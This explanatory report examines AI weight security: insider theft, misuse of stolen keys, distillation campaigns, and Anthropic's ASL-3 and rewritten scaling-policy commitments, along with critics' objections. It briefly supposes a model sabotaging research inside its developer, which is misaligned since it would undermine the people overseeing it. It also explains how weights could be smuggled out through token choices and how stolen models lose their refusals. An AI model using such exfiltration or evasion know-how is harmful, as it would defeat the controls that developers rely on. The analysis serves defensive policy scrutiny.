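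In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Over about a year from May 2022, he had copied more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal account. The pages described the chips in Google's AI supercomputers and the software that makes thousands of those chips work together. While still at Google, he was setting up his own AI company in China.

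Neither the OpenAI hacker nor Ding is known to have obtained any weights, so the safeguards on OpenAI's and Google's models continued to work as before. Ding's material could help a well-funded company or a government build its own model, but it would be nearly useless to a novice looking for help with a weapon.

Ding's case is also the best-documented example of an insider taking files from a leading AI developer. He was an engineer with routine access, and he removed confidential files for months before Google found out in late 2023. The case shows that a determined employee can go unnoticed for a long time, even at a company with a large security staff. It doesn't show that he could have taken a model, because Google may well guard its weights more closely than its chip designs.

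Stolen secrets can also lead to further intrusions. Inc. Russia reports that after the Fireworks breach, an attacker used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension for Cursor, a popular programming tool. Unlike chip designs, passwords and keys are dangerous because a small group can use them immediately. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a July intrusion, later traced to OpenAI's AI agents, that exposed internal datasets and several credentials. It reports no evidence of tampering with public models.

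### Use of a model without permission

Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, only to selected partners in a programme called Project Glasswing. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reports that a small group from a private Discord channel gained access to the model through an outside contractor's systems on the day Anthropic announced the programme in April 2026. Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

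One member of the group was an Anthropic contractor, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by Fortune (2026). The group also benefited from information about Anthropic's practices that other hackers had taken from Mercor, an AI training startup. The group had used Mythos continuously since the release and still had access when Bloomberg published its story, but had reportedly not carried out any cyberattacks.

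As far as anyone outside Anthropic knows, the group did not get the weights, so it could not retrain the model and Anthropic could still cut off its access. But vetting was one of the main protections for Mythos, and it failed on the first day. *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement, which refers to "a report claiming unauthorized access". This wording suggests that the company learned of the problem from outside, in which case its monitoring had not identified the group either.

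Monitoring has worked in other cases. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support developing biological weapons. The company banned and reported accounts and used what it learned to improve its safeguards.

Criminals now sell unauthorised use of models as a business. They steal the access keys of paying customers, run models at the customers' expense, and resell the access. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) cites a count by the security firm Wiz of at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents between October and early November 2026. Wiz followed two stolen keys:

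| | Time from first test to heavy use | Calls during heavy use | Successful calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| First key | Four days | About 800,000 in 30 hours | About 90 per cent |
| Second key | Seven days | About 1.7 million in 13 hours | More than a million |

Wiz put the combined cost at over $100,000. Greig reports that Google's security researchers saw fraudulent charges reach $1 million at some organisations before anyone revoked the access. The researchers also found that some groups specialise in breaking in, then pass the access to others who sell it.

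A buyer of stolen access still faces the model's refusals and any classifiers that apply to the account. But the usage is recorded under the victim's account, so a ban falls on the victim and the buyer can move on to another key. The risk is greater if the victim is a vetted customer with fewer restrictions, because whoever holds the key may get the same privileges. In the formula from the first section, stolen access raises j, the chance that safeguards fail against someone using the product, but not s, because nobody has obtained the weights.

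### Copying a model through its answers

AI companies routinely use distillation, training one model on another's answers, to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets |
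|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, rewording of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, evidence from industry partners. It detected MiniMax's campaign while the campaign was still active. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

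The 16 million exchanges average about 670 per account, as many as many ordinary customers would produce. Anthropic therefore looks for groups of accounts that send similar requests, but it says new accounts replace the ones it bans. Stolen keys could make the task even harder. At the rate Wiz observed for the second key, someone using one key could get as many answers in about two hours as Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek's whole campaign.

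Other companies made similar complaints. Google counted more than 100,000 prompts intended to copy the reasoning of its Gemini models, and OpenAI accused DeepSeek in a memo to a US House committee, as Fox News reported. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI widened the accusation to six companies. They say in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns*, the agencies also claim that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on data from Claude Fable, a public model with some of the abilities of Mythos.

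China has rejected the accusations, and the accusers have interests of their own. Anthropic, for example, competes with these companies and uses its findings to argue for controls on chip exports. American developers also train their models on one another's outputs. Engadget reports that Elon Musk admitted in court that his company xAI had used OpenAI's output this way. The dispute is partly about terms of service and commercial rivalry rather than safety.

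It is also uncertain how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says that "much" of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models. Counts of accounts and tokens show how many answers a company collected, but not how much its models improved as a result. A company that can train a model like Kimi K3 must also have considerable skill and computing power of its own.

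Distillation matters for safeguard credit mainly if dangerous abilities pass to the new model. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, so dangerous capabilities could spread without them. This is plausible, because the new model learns only what its maker trains it to do, but Anthropic's post reports no tests of the distilled models. The original's safeguards also limit what a rival can collect. If a classifier blocks an answer about making a pathogen, the rival can't train on it.

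The campaigns Anthropic described mostly targeted general skills such as reasoning and coding, which are directly useful for hacking. These skills could also help with biological weapons if the new model learned the biology from other sources. The rival could then publish its model, as DeepSeek and Moonshot have done, and anyone could download it and remove any refusals.

Distillation can therefore bypass both the product's safeguards and the protection of the weights. Someone intent on misuse might get a similar ability from the rival's model without touching the original. Stronger defences around the weight files don't prevent this, because the rival needs only the original model's answers. Limits on accounts and queries help, but Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that foreign developers have also bought records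 of conversations from legitimate accounts. A developer can hardly ban a customer for a normal-looking conversation that was sold later.

### Thefts that never become public

No theft of leading closed weights has been confirmed, but this is only weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so the developer may not notice the theft. Ding's case shows how long an insider can go undetected. The thieves best able to avoid detection are probably states, which have strong reasons to keep a theft secret.

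Companies also don't always disclose the breaches they find. In April 2023, OpenAI told its staff and board about the forum intrusion but did not tell the public or the FBI, reasoning that the hacker had taken no customer data and posed no threat to national security. The public learned of it from the press more than a year later.

Even an honest early statement about an intrusion can be wrong. Infobae reported on 7 November 2026 that Fireworks had found no evidence of access to models or training data. Two days later, the company said that the intruders had affected both.

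American legislators don't have a full picture of attempts to steal model weights either. Few cases of stolen weights are known, according to *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper. The report describes letters in which Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) for data on every known attempt by China or other hostile actors to get at their weights. He warned that a theft by China could erase the American lead in AI, and that a theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger humanity. The companies did not immediately respond to Reuters.

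A short calculation shows how much the silence is worth. Let t be the chance, before considering the public record, that a theft has happened, and d the chance that such a theft would have become public by now. If nobody has reported a theft, the chance that one has happened is:

t × (1 − d) / (1 − t × d)

Suppose the initial estimate of the chance that a model's weights have been stolen or leaked is 20 per cent, and no incident has been publicly reported. If an incident had only a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, as might be true of a theft by an intelligence agency, the lack of reports lowers the estimate to about 18 per cent. If it had a 95 per cent chance, as might be true of a leak on a public website, the estimate falls to about 1 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, but a public leak is more likely to become known than a covert theft. The world learned of the LLaMA and Mistral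 leaks because the leakers posted the files publicly.

The absence of public reports is fairly good evidence that no one has posted the weights of a leading closed model online, which is how a novice would be most likely to get them. It is much weaker evidence that no state has a copy, or that no thief has quietly sold one to a group with the money to run it. The record is also short. Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections in May 2025, so thieves have had less than two years to try to steal models that their own developers consider potentially dangerous enough to need such protections.

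## Anthropic's ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4, 2025

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 protections when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set separate requirements for deployment safeguards and weight security, and listed the kinds of thieves that the security had to stop. The policy had taken effect eight days before the release and stayed in force until a rewritten policy replaced it in February 2026.

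### Why the policy required two standards

The relevant threshold for Opus 4 was CBRN-3. A model reaches it if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This help is measured against what the same people could do with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. Anthropic was concerned that such a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this kind of damage, and saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

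A model at CBRN-3 had to meet both ASL-3 standards. The deployment standard required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and the security standard required it to show that it was "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". In the formula from the first section, the deployment standard is meant to lower j (the chance that the safeguards fail) and the security standard to lower s (the chance that the misuse actor gets the weights).

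In its report on activating ASL-3, Anthropic links the risk of theft, which would put a model beyond its monitoring and safeguards, to how it expected people to misuse the model. Biosecurity experts had advised it that building a weapon is a long process with many points of failure, so an AI model would contribute mostly through repeated help over a long time. The deployment safeguards therefore focus on "universal" jailbreaks, which work reliably rather than once. A thief would have that lasting access without a jailbreak, and the stolen model would work at full strength, whereas some jailbreaks make a model's answers much worse.

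The deployment standard depended on the weights staying private. It required red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, to show that people with realistic resources were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic warned in a footnote that passing could be "difficult or impossible" if the weights were released, because fine-tuning would probably make the safeguards easy to remove. The experiments on open-weight models support that warning.

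However, the red-teaming requirement covered only "generally accessible systems", which would not include a thief's private copy. Only the security standard dealt with theft, so Opus 4 could pass the deployment tests no matter how easy it was to steal.

Anthropic accounted for weight theft when it measured how dangerous a model was. The policy required evaluators to assume that jailbreaks and weight theft were possible, and therefore to test versions without refusal training. They also had to consider what an attacker could add through fine-tuning and expert prompting, and leave some margin for a theft in the months after the tests. OpenAI used similar reasoning in its worst-case study of gpt-oss.

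If Anthropic could not meet a standard immediately, it could use temporary measures that gave the same assurance, such as moving the weights to an isolated network. If those failed, the policy required it to withdraw the model from use or, if the failure was in security, to delete the weights. Anthropic could continue training equally capable models once it met the security standard, even if it had not met the deployment standard. This makes sense because outsiders can steal an unreleased model even though they can't misuse it through the product.

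### The misuse actor and the thieves

The deployment standard was meant to guard against people with a basic scientific education, and the security standard against a different, mostly more skilled group.

| Possible thief | Did the security standard cover them? |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers and organised cybercrime groups | Yes |
| Terrorist organisations | Yes |
| Corporate espionage teams | Yes |
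| Insiders without access to systems that process the weights | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes using broad, untargeted methods | Yes |
| State-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic | No |
| About ten non-state groups with state-level resources, able to build new attacks on unknown software flaws | No |
| Insiders who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request it | No |
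| Insiders working for a state | No |

Terrorist organisations are the clearest example of a group that both standards cover, since they might steal a model and also want a weapon. A science graduate acting alone would have little chance of stealing the weights from Anthropic and would be more likely to get them from someone else.

Anthropic left targeted state attacks and the ten or so elite groups out of the scope of its ASL-3 protections because further testing "should confirm" that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. A state with its own weapons scientists would presumably learn little from a model that is dangerous mainly because it can help undergraduates. The policy set a higher threshold, CBRN-4, for models that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. Anthropic expected to require stronger ASL-4 protections at that threshold,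 and determined before the release that Opus 4 did not need them.

This reasoning is fairly convincing for a state that keeps the stolen model to itself. It fits the ten non-state groups less well, because the policy defines them by their resources and hacking skill. One of the world's best hacking groups could know no biology, and the model might then help it a great deal. The reasoning also does not cover a thief who passes the weights to someone else.

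The ASL-3 standard is close to RAND's SL3 against outside attackers but weaker against insiders. SL3 should withstand an insider with significant access, whereas ASL-3 excluded insiders with access to the most important systems from its scope. Anthropic cited RAND's report as guidance but did not commit to SL3.

### Controls on access to the weights

In its announcement, Anthropic described more than 100 security controls. They cover the stages of a theft, from breaking into an employee's laptop or a supplier's software to gaining wider access and getting the data out. Many are standard practice at security-conscious companies.

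The most important control on staff is two-party access. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get approval from a second person at the time of the request. The permission then expires automatically. A hacker who takes over one employee's account still needs the second person's approval. But a busy colleague may approve a plausible request without looking closely, and two employees acting together could defeat the system.

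Software allowlisting protects employees' computers by letting only approved programs run. This blocks new malware that ordinary antivirus software can miss because it looks for programs known to be bad. Anthropic claims only that allowlisting and its monitoring software together block "less sophisticated malware". An attacker may also be able to misuse an approved program.

Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review, and engineers must sign their changes cryptographically so that others can verify who made them. Anthropic also uses Claude to help review routine changes. These measures are meant to stop an attacker from adding harmful code to the software that handles the weights.

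The large cloud companies that offer Claude to their customers also hold copies of Anthropic's models. The policy required Anthropic to document how models would meet the standard in a partner's environment. Partners have to apply equivalent controls, including multi-factor login, code review by more than one person, separation from other systems, protection against insiders, audit logs and penetration tests. The Mistral leak, which came from a customer's employee, shows why these rules are needed. Anthropic has not published evidence of how well each partner follows them.

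In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for these controls, which is still on its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). The plan included decoy files of fake weights to expose intruders, and research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the real weights. The activation report confirms that the company uses decoys but does not specify whether they include fake weights.

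The public evidence that the controls work is limited. Anthropic says outside auditors examined an early design and suggested important improvements, but it did not publish their findings. The standard required Anthropic only to develop plans for audits. In its policy, Anthropic expected 5 to 10 per cent of employees to work on security or closely related tasks, and it reported 5.2 per cent. Its list of future work included "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls", so some controls evidently had gaps when Opus 4 went on sale. A company has good reasons to keep such details secret, but outsiders must therefore rely on Anthropic's word for much of the security standard.

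### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic singled out one control as more experimental: a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a similar limit. The time needed to copy a model is:

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 / bits per second

The 8 converts bytes to bits. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is 8 trillion bits. The table shows how long sending that much data takes and how much would get out if the defender stopped the transfer after a week.

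| Outgoing rate | Time to copy the model | Share copied after seven days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours | All |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours | All |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days | 76 per cent |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | 8 per cent |

At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy the model weights overnight, before the security staff arrived. A lower bandwidth limit only slows the theft, so it is of little use unless someone is watching the traffic and can cut it off.

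The model size and rates here are illustrative, since Anthropic has published neither the size of Opus 4 nor the limit it applied. In 2025 Anthropic called the controls preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they were not yet that low at release.

A thief could also cut the transfer from 93 days to about 46 by storing each parameter in half a byte, probably with some loss of quality. With ten separate routes out, each limited to a megabit a second, the copy would take just over nine days. The limit therefore has to apply to all outgoing traffic combined, and to every place that holds a copy. It doesn't help against someone who steals a storage drive.

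Anthropic reports that setting the limits has already made suspicious traffic easier to detect, because its staff first had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. The company also sees the limits as preparation in case it one day has to keep weights on networks with no outside connection.

### Weights hidden in the model's answers

A company that sells access to a model has to send answers to customers, which limits how far it can reduce its outgoing traffic. If 100,000 people each receive 100 characters a second, the answers alone come to about 80 megabits a second. An attacker who replaced all of that traffic with weights could copy the trillion-parameter model in 28 hours. Customers would notice at once, so the attacker would have to hide the weights inside answers that look normal.

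This is possible because a language model usually picks each token partly at random from several likely ones. An attacker who controls the server can use those choices to encode a hidden message while the answer still reads naturally, for example by picking an even-numbered token from the model's vocabulary to send a 0 and an odd-numbered one to send a 1. At one hidden bit per token, an attacker who collected a million tokens a second could copy the model in 93 days. At a thousand tokens a second it would take about 250 years, so the method is a serious threat only if the attacker can read a large share of the service's output.

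A defender can check for such messages by rerunning a sample of the prompts on a trusted machine with the same random numbers. An uncompromised server should have chosen nearly the same tokens, with a few differences caused by hardware rounding. Too many differences suggest that someone has interfered with the choices. An attacker could still hide a little data in the rounding differences, but a check that limited them to a hundredth of a bit per token would lengthen the 93 days to about 25 years. The trusted machine has to be out of the attacker's reach, and running prompts twice costs money. The ASL-3 controls that Anthropic described in 2025 do not include such a check.

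### The change of 14 May 2025

Eight days before the release, Anthropic narrowed the range of insiders its security standard covered. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), the company had promised controls against "most insider risk", excluding only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". In Version 2.2, it promised controls against "basic" insider risk, meaning risk from people without any access to systems that process the weights. Version 2.2 excluded "sophisticated" insiders, defined as everyone who has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access.

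The label "sophisticated" is misleading because it depends on a person's access, not their skill. An engineer with routine access counts as sophisticated even with no particular skill at theft. The ASL-3 standard would therefore not have covered an Anthropic engineer who used routine access to take the weights, as Linwei Ding did with Google's chip designs.

The change also fits poorly with two-party access, because the new footnote excluded employees who can request temporary access, and those are the insiders whom two-party access most directly restrains. Anthropic kept the control anyway, and it still helps protect against outside hackers, whom the standard did cover. When it announced ASL-3, the company also said it would keep improving its defences against more sophisticated insiders. The exclusion therefore reduced what Anthropic had to demonstrate, but may not have changed its security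 practices.

Anthropic described the change as "a minor revision" and gave its reasons in the policy's changelog. It said that the danger at CBRN-3 came from many people using a model without safeguards, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than a theft to lead to this. It added that the few employees capable of stealing a model would not significantly change the risk.

The point about jailbreaks is plausible, because anyone with an account can use a published jailbreak, while running a stolen model takes expensive hardware. But unlike a theft, a jailbreak may be temporary. The point about employees holds if the concern is that they would use the model themselves, since they would add only a few users. It is weaker if one of them might leak the weights, because a single leak could give any number of people access to the model.

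The security standard also applied on its own to another threshold, AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. The company argued that the danger at this threshold came mainly from a model sabotaging work inside the company, which could happen without anyone stealing the weights.

### Ryan Greenblatt's objections

The day after the release, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt accused Anthropic of "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" to meet its own requirements (*Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes*, 2025). "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic published the new version with a changelog. But its activation report listed the excluded insiders without mentioning that the exclusion was eight days old.

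Greenblatt doubted that the change was minor. Anthropic had not said how many employees had access to "systems that process model weights", or what the phrase meant. He guessed that the phrase could cover anyone who could work with the weights outside a tightly restricted interface, which might be much of the technical staff. He also argued that excluding insiders weakens the defence against outsiders, because criminal groups often break in by taking over an employee's account. If an employee could steal the weights without help, a hacker using that employee's account could probably steal them too.

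Two-party access partly answers this objection, since one stolen account should not be enough to access the weights. But it helps only to the extent that it would also stop a dishonest employee, and Anthropic no longer had to show that it would.

He also disputed Anthropic's reasons, arguing that as models become more valuable, people will have other motives for stealing them, and that a model stolen for commercial reasons could still spread widely and reach someone who wants a weapon. However, he had some sympathy for the view that security mattered less at CBRN-3, and he thought the temporary risk from Opus 4 was not very large.

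His objection was stronger for AI R&D-4. A hostile or less careful developer that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own research, even if the model never sabotaged anything inside Anthropic. ASL-3 security would also have to be good enough for every model between AI R&D-4 and the next threshold, AI R&D-5, which Anthropic defined as roughly two years of recent AI progress in one. A model just below that threshold would be enormously valuable to steal.

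This part of the argument was about future models. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to Opus 4 because of concerns about weapons. In February 2026, it judged that the newer Claude Opus 4.6 had still not reached the AI R&D-4 threshold, although it said this was becoming harder to rule out with confidence.

Greenblatt also raised the possibility that Anthropic had briefly broken its own policy, which required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could not rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that conclusion about Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the new standard, it would have been in breach until the change. The timing makes this suspicion reasonable but doesn't prove it. As Greenblatt acknowledged, Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. It might also have reached its conclusion after the change, at most eight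 days before the release. He added that other AI companies' security commitments were mostly worse.

### Employees of cloud companies

In late 2025, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, pointed out in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* that a model is only as secure as the companies that host it. Zach Stein-Perlman, another critic of AI companies' safety commitments, had commented publicly on the issue over two months earlier.

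Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage teams, but Habryka concluded that it was probably in breach of its policy. Amazon and Google run Claude in many of their data centres, and Microsoft had just announced that it would too. If a senior executive at one of these companies ordered an espionage team to take the weights, the team could have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. Habryka thought a competent team could then extract the weights without much difficulty.

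He had no inside knowledge of the security arrangements, and his argument depends on an executive being willing to risk a huge scandal. He estimated about a 6 per cent chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year. He objected that Anthropic's actions did not match its written commitment, though he did not think its choice was especially reckless.

Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its deployment environments, including the cloud, without exception. According to Habryka, Clinton later added briefly that the change of 14 May addressed the concern. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, said the same in the public discussion. In his view, people at a cloud company with authorised access count as insiders, so the new footnote excluded them. At this level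 of capability, he was mainly worried about individual terrorists and small groups, and he thought security that could stop most opportunistic attackers was enough to contain that threat.

Habryka answered that nearly everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff and perhaps its contractors. He estimated that, on the broader reading, the footnote excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people rather than the 50 to 100 he and others had assumed. Karnofsky did not believe that thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights.

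Anthropic's reason for the exclusion was that few people were capable of theft, so assessing it requires knowing how many. Suppose each person with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, independently of the others. With 75 people, the chance of at least one theft is about 0.7 per cent. With 2,500 people, it is about 22 per cent. The 1 in 10,000 figure is invented, and good controls could make it much smaller.

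The exchange also revealed confusion about the policy's wording. Karnofsky said he had understood sophisticated insiders to be people with authorised access to the weights themselves, and that even after asking around he wasn't sure why the policy referred to systems that process them. The difference matters in a data centre, where a technician may be able to log in to a machine, or open it, without being authorised to access the weights stored on it. The standard still had to stop that technician on Karnofsky's reading, but not on a literal reading of the footnote. Karnofsky guessed that such a person would find it quite difficult to steal the weights, though he was not confident, and said he would push for the next version of the policy to clarify or revise the point.

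## Anthropic's rewritten policy, 2026

Version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, did not settle which insiders Anthropic has to guard against. The list of potential thieves moved from the policy to Anthropic's risk reports, but the disputed phrase about "systems that process model weights" is unchanged.

The larger change was to what Anthropic promises. In Version 2.2, Anthropic described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safety and security measures that keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company thinks every leading developer should do from what it will do regardless of the others. Anthropic treats the industry recommendations as a guide and says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It promises a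 risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals.

Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from 8 July, keeps the same structure.

### A single argument for misuse and theft

In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic no longer sets separate standards for deployment and security. For weapons, it recommends that a developer make a strong argument that dangerous people will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe "via their usage of product surfaces or via theft of model weights".

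This is closer to the formula in the first section than the 2025 policy was. If one argument has to cover both routes, weak security uses up risk that the developer could otherwise have allowed for jailbreaks. Suppose the developer may accept a total risk of at most L, and set H, the harm, to 1. Then s, the chance that the misuse actor gets the weights, has to satisfy:

s ≤ (L − j) / (1 − j)

If L is 0.03 and the chance j that the safeguards fail is 0.02, s can be at most about 0.01. Halving j to 0.01 lets s rise to about 0.02. If j is above 0.03, no amount of weight security is enough. Anthropic gives no value for L, so a developer has to judge what counts as "significantly" more likely and what counts as a strong argument.

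### The two columns compared

Anthropic sets out its own plan and its recommendations side by side, in a table with a row for each capability threshold.

| Threshold | Recommendation for the industry | Anthropic's own plan |
|---|---|---|
| Non-novel chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument about individuals and fairly small teams; precautions against opportunistic theft | Maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections |
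| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A strong argument that also covers well-resourced groups; security roughly at RAND's SL4 | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, applied to more kinds of use; warnings and proposals for policymakers |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | A strong argument that AI systems will not commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences | Report on capabilities, monitoring and risk |
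| Automated research | A strong argument that covers teams backed by top-tier states, and insiders with the highest access; security roughly at SL4 | Research projects on extreme security, central records of AI development, automated searches for jailbreaks, alignment tests and risk reports |

The non-novel row continues the old CBRN-3 threshold for chemical and biological weapons. For this row, the plan may exceed the recommendation, because ASL-3 is meant to stop organised criminals and corporate spies as well as opportunists. Anthropic expects to meet the recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it.

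Anthropic makes no such prediction in the novel-weapons row. It plans to extend its deployment safeguards to more kinds of dangerous request, but it sets only its existing level of weight security. Under Version 2.2, it had expected to need the stronger ASL-4 protections for models that could help state weapons programmes.

The gap is also wide for automated research. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It also crosses the threshold if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automated research, and the doubling seems likely to lead to further acceleration. Anthropic would then want the industry to guard against even its most privileged employees, including a company's chief executive, but ASL-3 does not cover such insiders.

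SL4 is a surprisingly low standard for that row, because a model that could automate AI research would be an obvious target for the top-priority state operations that only SL5 is meant to stop. Anthropic allows for this by saying that the level of security should depend on the strongest plausible attackers not bound by a credible safety regime. If the leading powers agreed to such a regime, developers would not have to treat them as threats, but without one, SL4 might not be enough.

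In Version 3.4, Anthropic also clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools merely keep progress from slowing down. This makes sense for a threshold meant to capture runaway acceleration, but a model could be extremely valuable to a thief well before it reaches that point. Anthropic says adding earlier thresholds with less demanding protections may be sensible, but it has not yet done so.

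### Anthropic's reasons and the objections

Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. The risk to the world depends on what every developer does. If one pauses to improve its protections while the rest continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the one that paused can no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

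A simple calculation shows how much the benefit of one company's security depends on others. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and a misuse actor has independent chances s₁ and s₂ of getting their weights. The chance of getting at least one set is:

1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂)

| Second developer's s₂ | Total if s₁ is 0.05 | Total if s₁ is 0.01 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0975 | 0.0595 | 0.038 |
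| 0.5 | 0.525 | 0.505 | 0.020 |

The same improvement by the first developer is worth about half as much when the other is careless. But classifiers lose value in the same way, because someone who can get an unguarded model elsewhere doesn't need to jailbreak Claude. The collective action problem is therefore a reason to expect less from any precaution one developer takes alone, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic would extend its classifiers at the novel-weapons threshold without promising better security for the weights. Cost might explain it, if SL4 costs much more than extending the classifiers.

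In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic gives several other reasons. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and competitors to act, but its tests were too ambiguous. Models pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the results do not prove that it is high. Governments had also moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness. Anthropic also quotes RAND's view that SL5 is "currently not possible" and will probably need help from the national security community.

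The RAND quotation supports only part of the decision. It is about SL5, while Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for both novel weapons and automated research. RAND's doubts about SL5 don't show that a company can't reach SL4.

Anthropic says it could have defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but this would have undermined their purpose. That concern is reasonable, because a company that cannot meet its own standard may be tempted to rewrite it shortly before a release, as critics suspected in May 2025. Anthropic instead published a demanding recommendation next to a weaker plan, which at least lets outsiders see the difference, and it has promised to use its risk reports to discuss any gaps.

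Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, concludes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models remain. He says Anthropic promises a good argument and also decides what counts as one. He thinks the soft commitments that matter most are the risk reports, the roadmap, and the points at which senior officials and the board can veto large advances. He does not expect the rest to change much about what the company does, though he accepts that it generally cares about safety.

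This objection matters for safeguard credit. If a model crosses the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic could release it behind better classifiers and count the reduction in risk from people using the product, without showing that a well-resourced group couldn't steal the weights. The recommendation calls for Anthropic to show this, but Anthropic has not made it a condition of release.

Anthropic does commit to something like the recommendations in two situations. If it has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at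 least as good as theirs.

"Highly capable" here means above the automated-research threshold. A model that crossed only the novel-weapons threshold would trigger neither promise, so the policy would not require Anthropic to reach SL4 before releasing it. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match any competitor that adopts a much better protection at a similar cost, but it does not promise a delay. It can still pause in other cases, as it made explicit in April.

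### Weight theft in the risk reports

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first under the new policy, assesses Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's other models. For non-novel weapons, it lists eight ways someone might get lasting help from a model. Two involve theft. The person who wants the weapon either steals the weights or uses a version without safeguards that a thief has made widely available.

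Anthropic thinks direct theft would be "very challenging for the majority of attackers". It considers the second case unlikely because the thief would also have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. This argument is reasonable for a stolen model offered as an online service, which a hosting company can remove. It is less convincing for a model shared on a file-sharing network, where Meta was unable to stop LLaMA from spreading.

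In a case between the two, a thief could sell or give the weights privately to a single group, which would not need to steal anything and would have no reason to make the model public. Anthropic redacted one of its eight cases, so it may have considered this one. In the public version, the discussion of onward transfer covers only wide availability.

The report is more precise about jailbreaks than about theft. Anthropic had earlier predicted that a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It knew of none since May 2025, though it admitted that fixing the jailbreaks it found privately took longer than it had hoped. The prediction is at least a partial, testable estimate of j. The public report gives only words such as "unlikely" for s, with no estimate of how often an attack might succeed.

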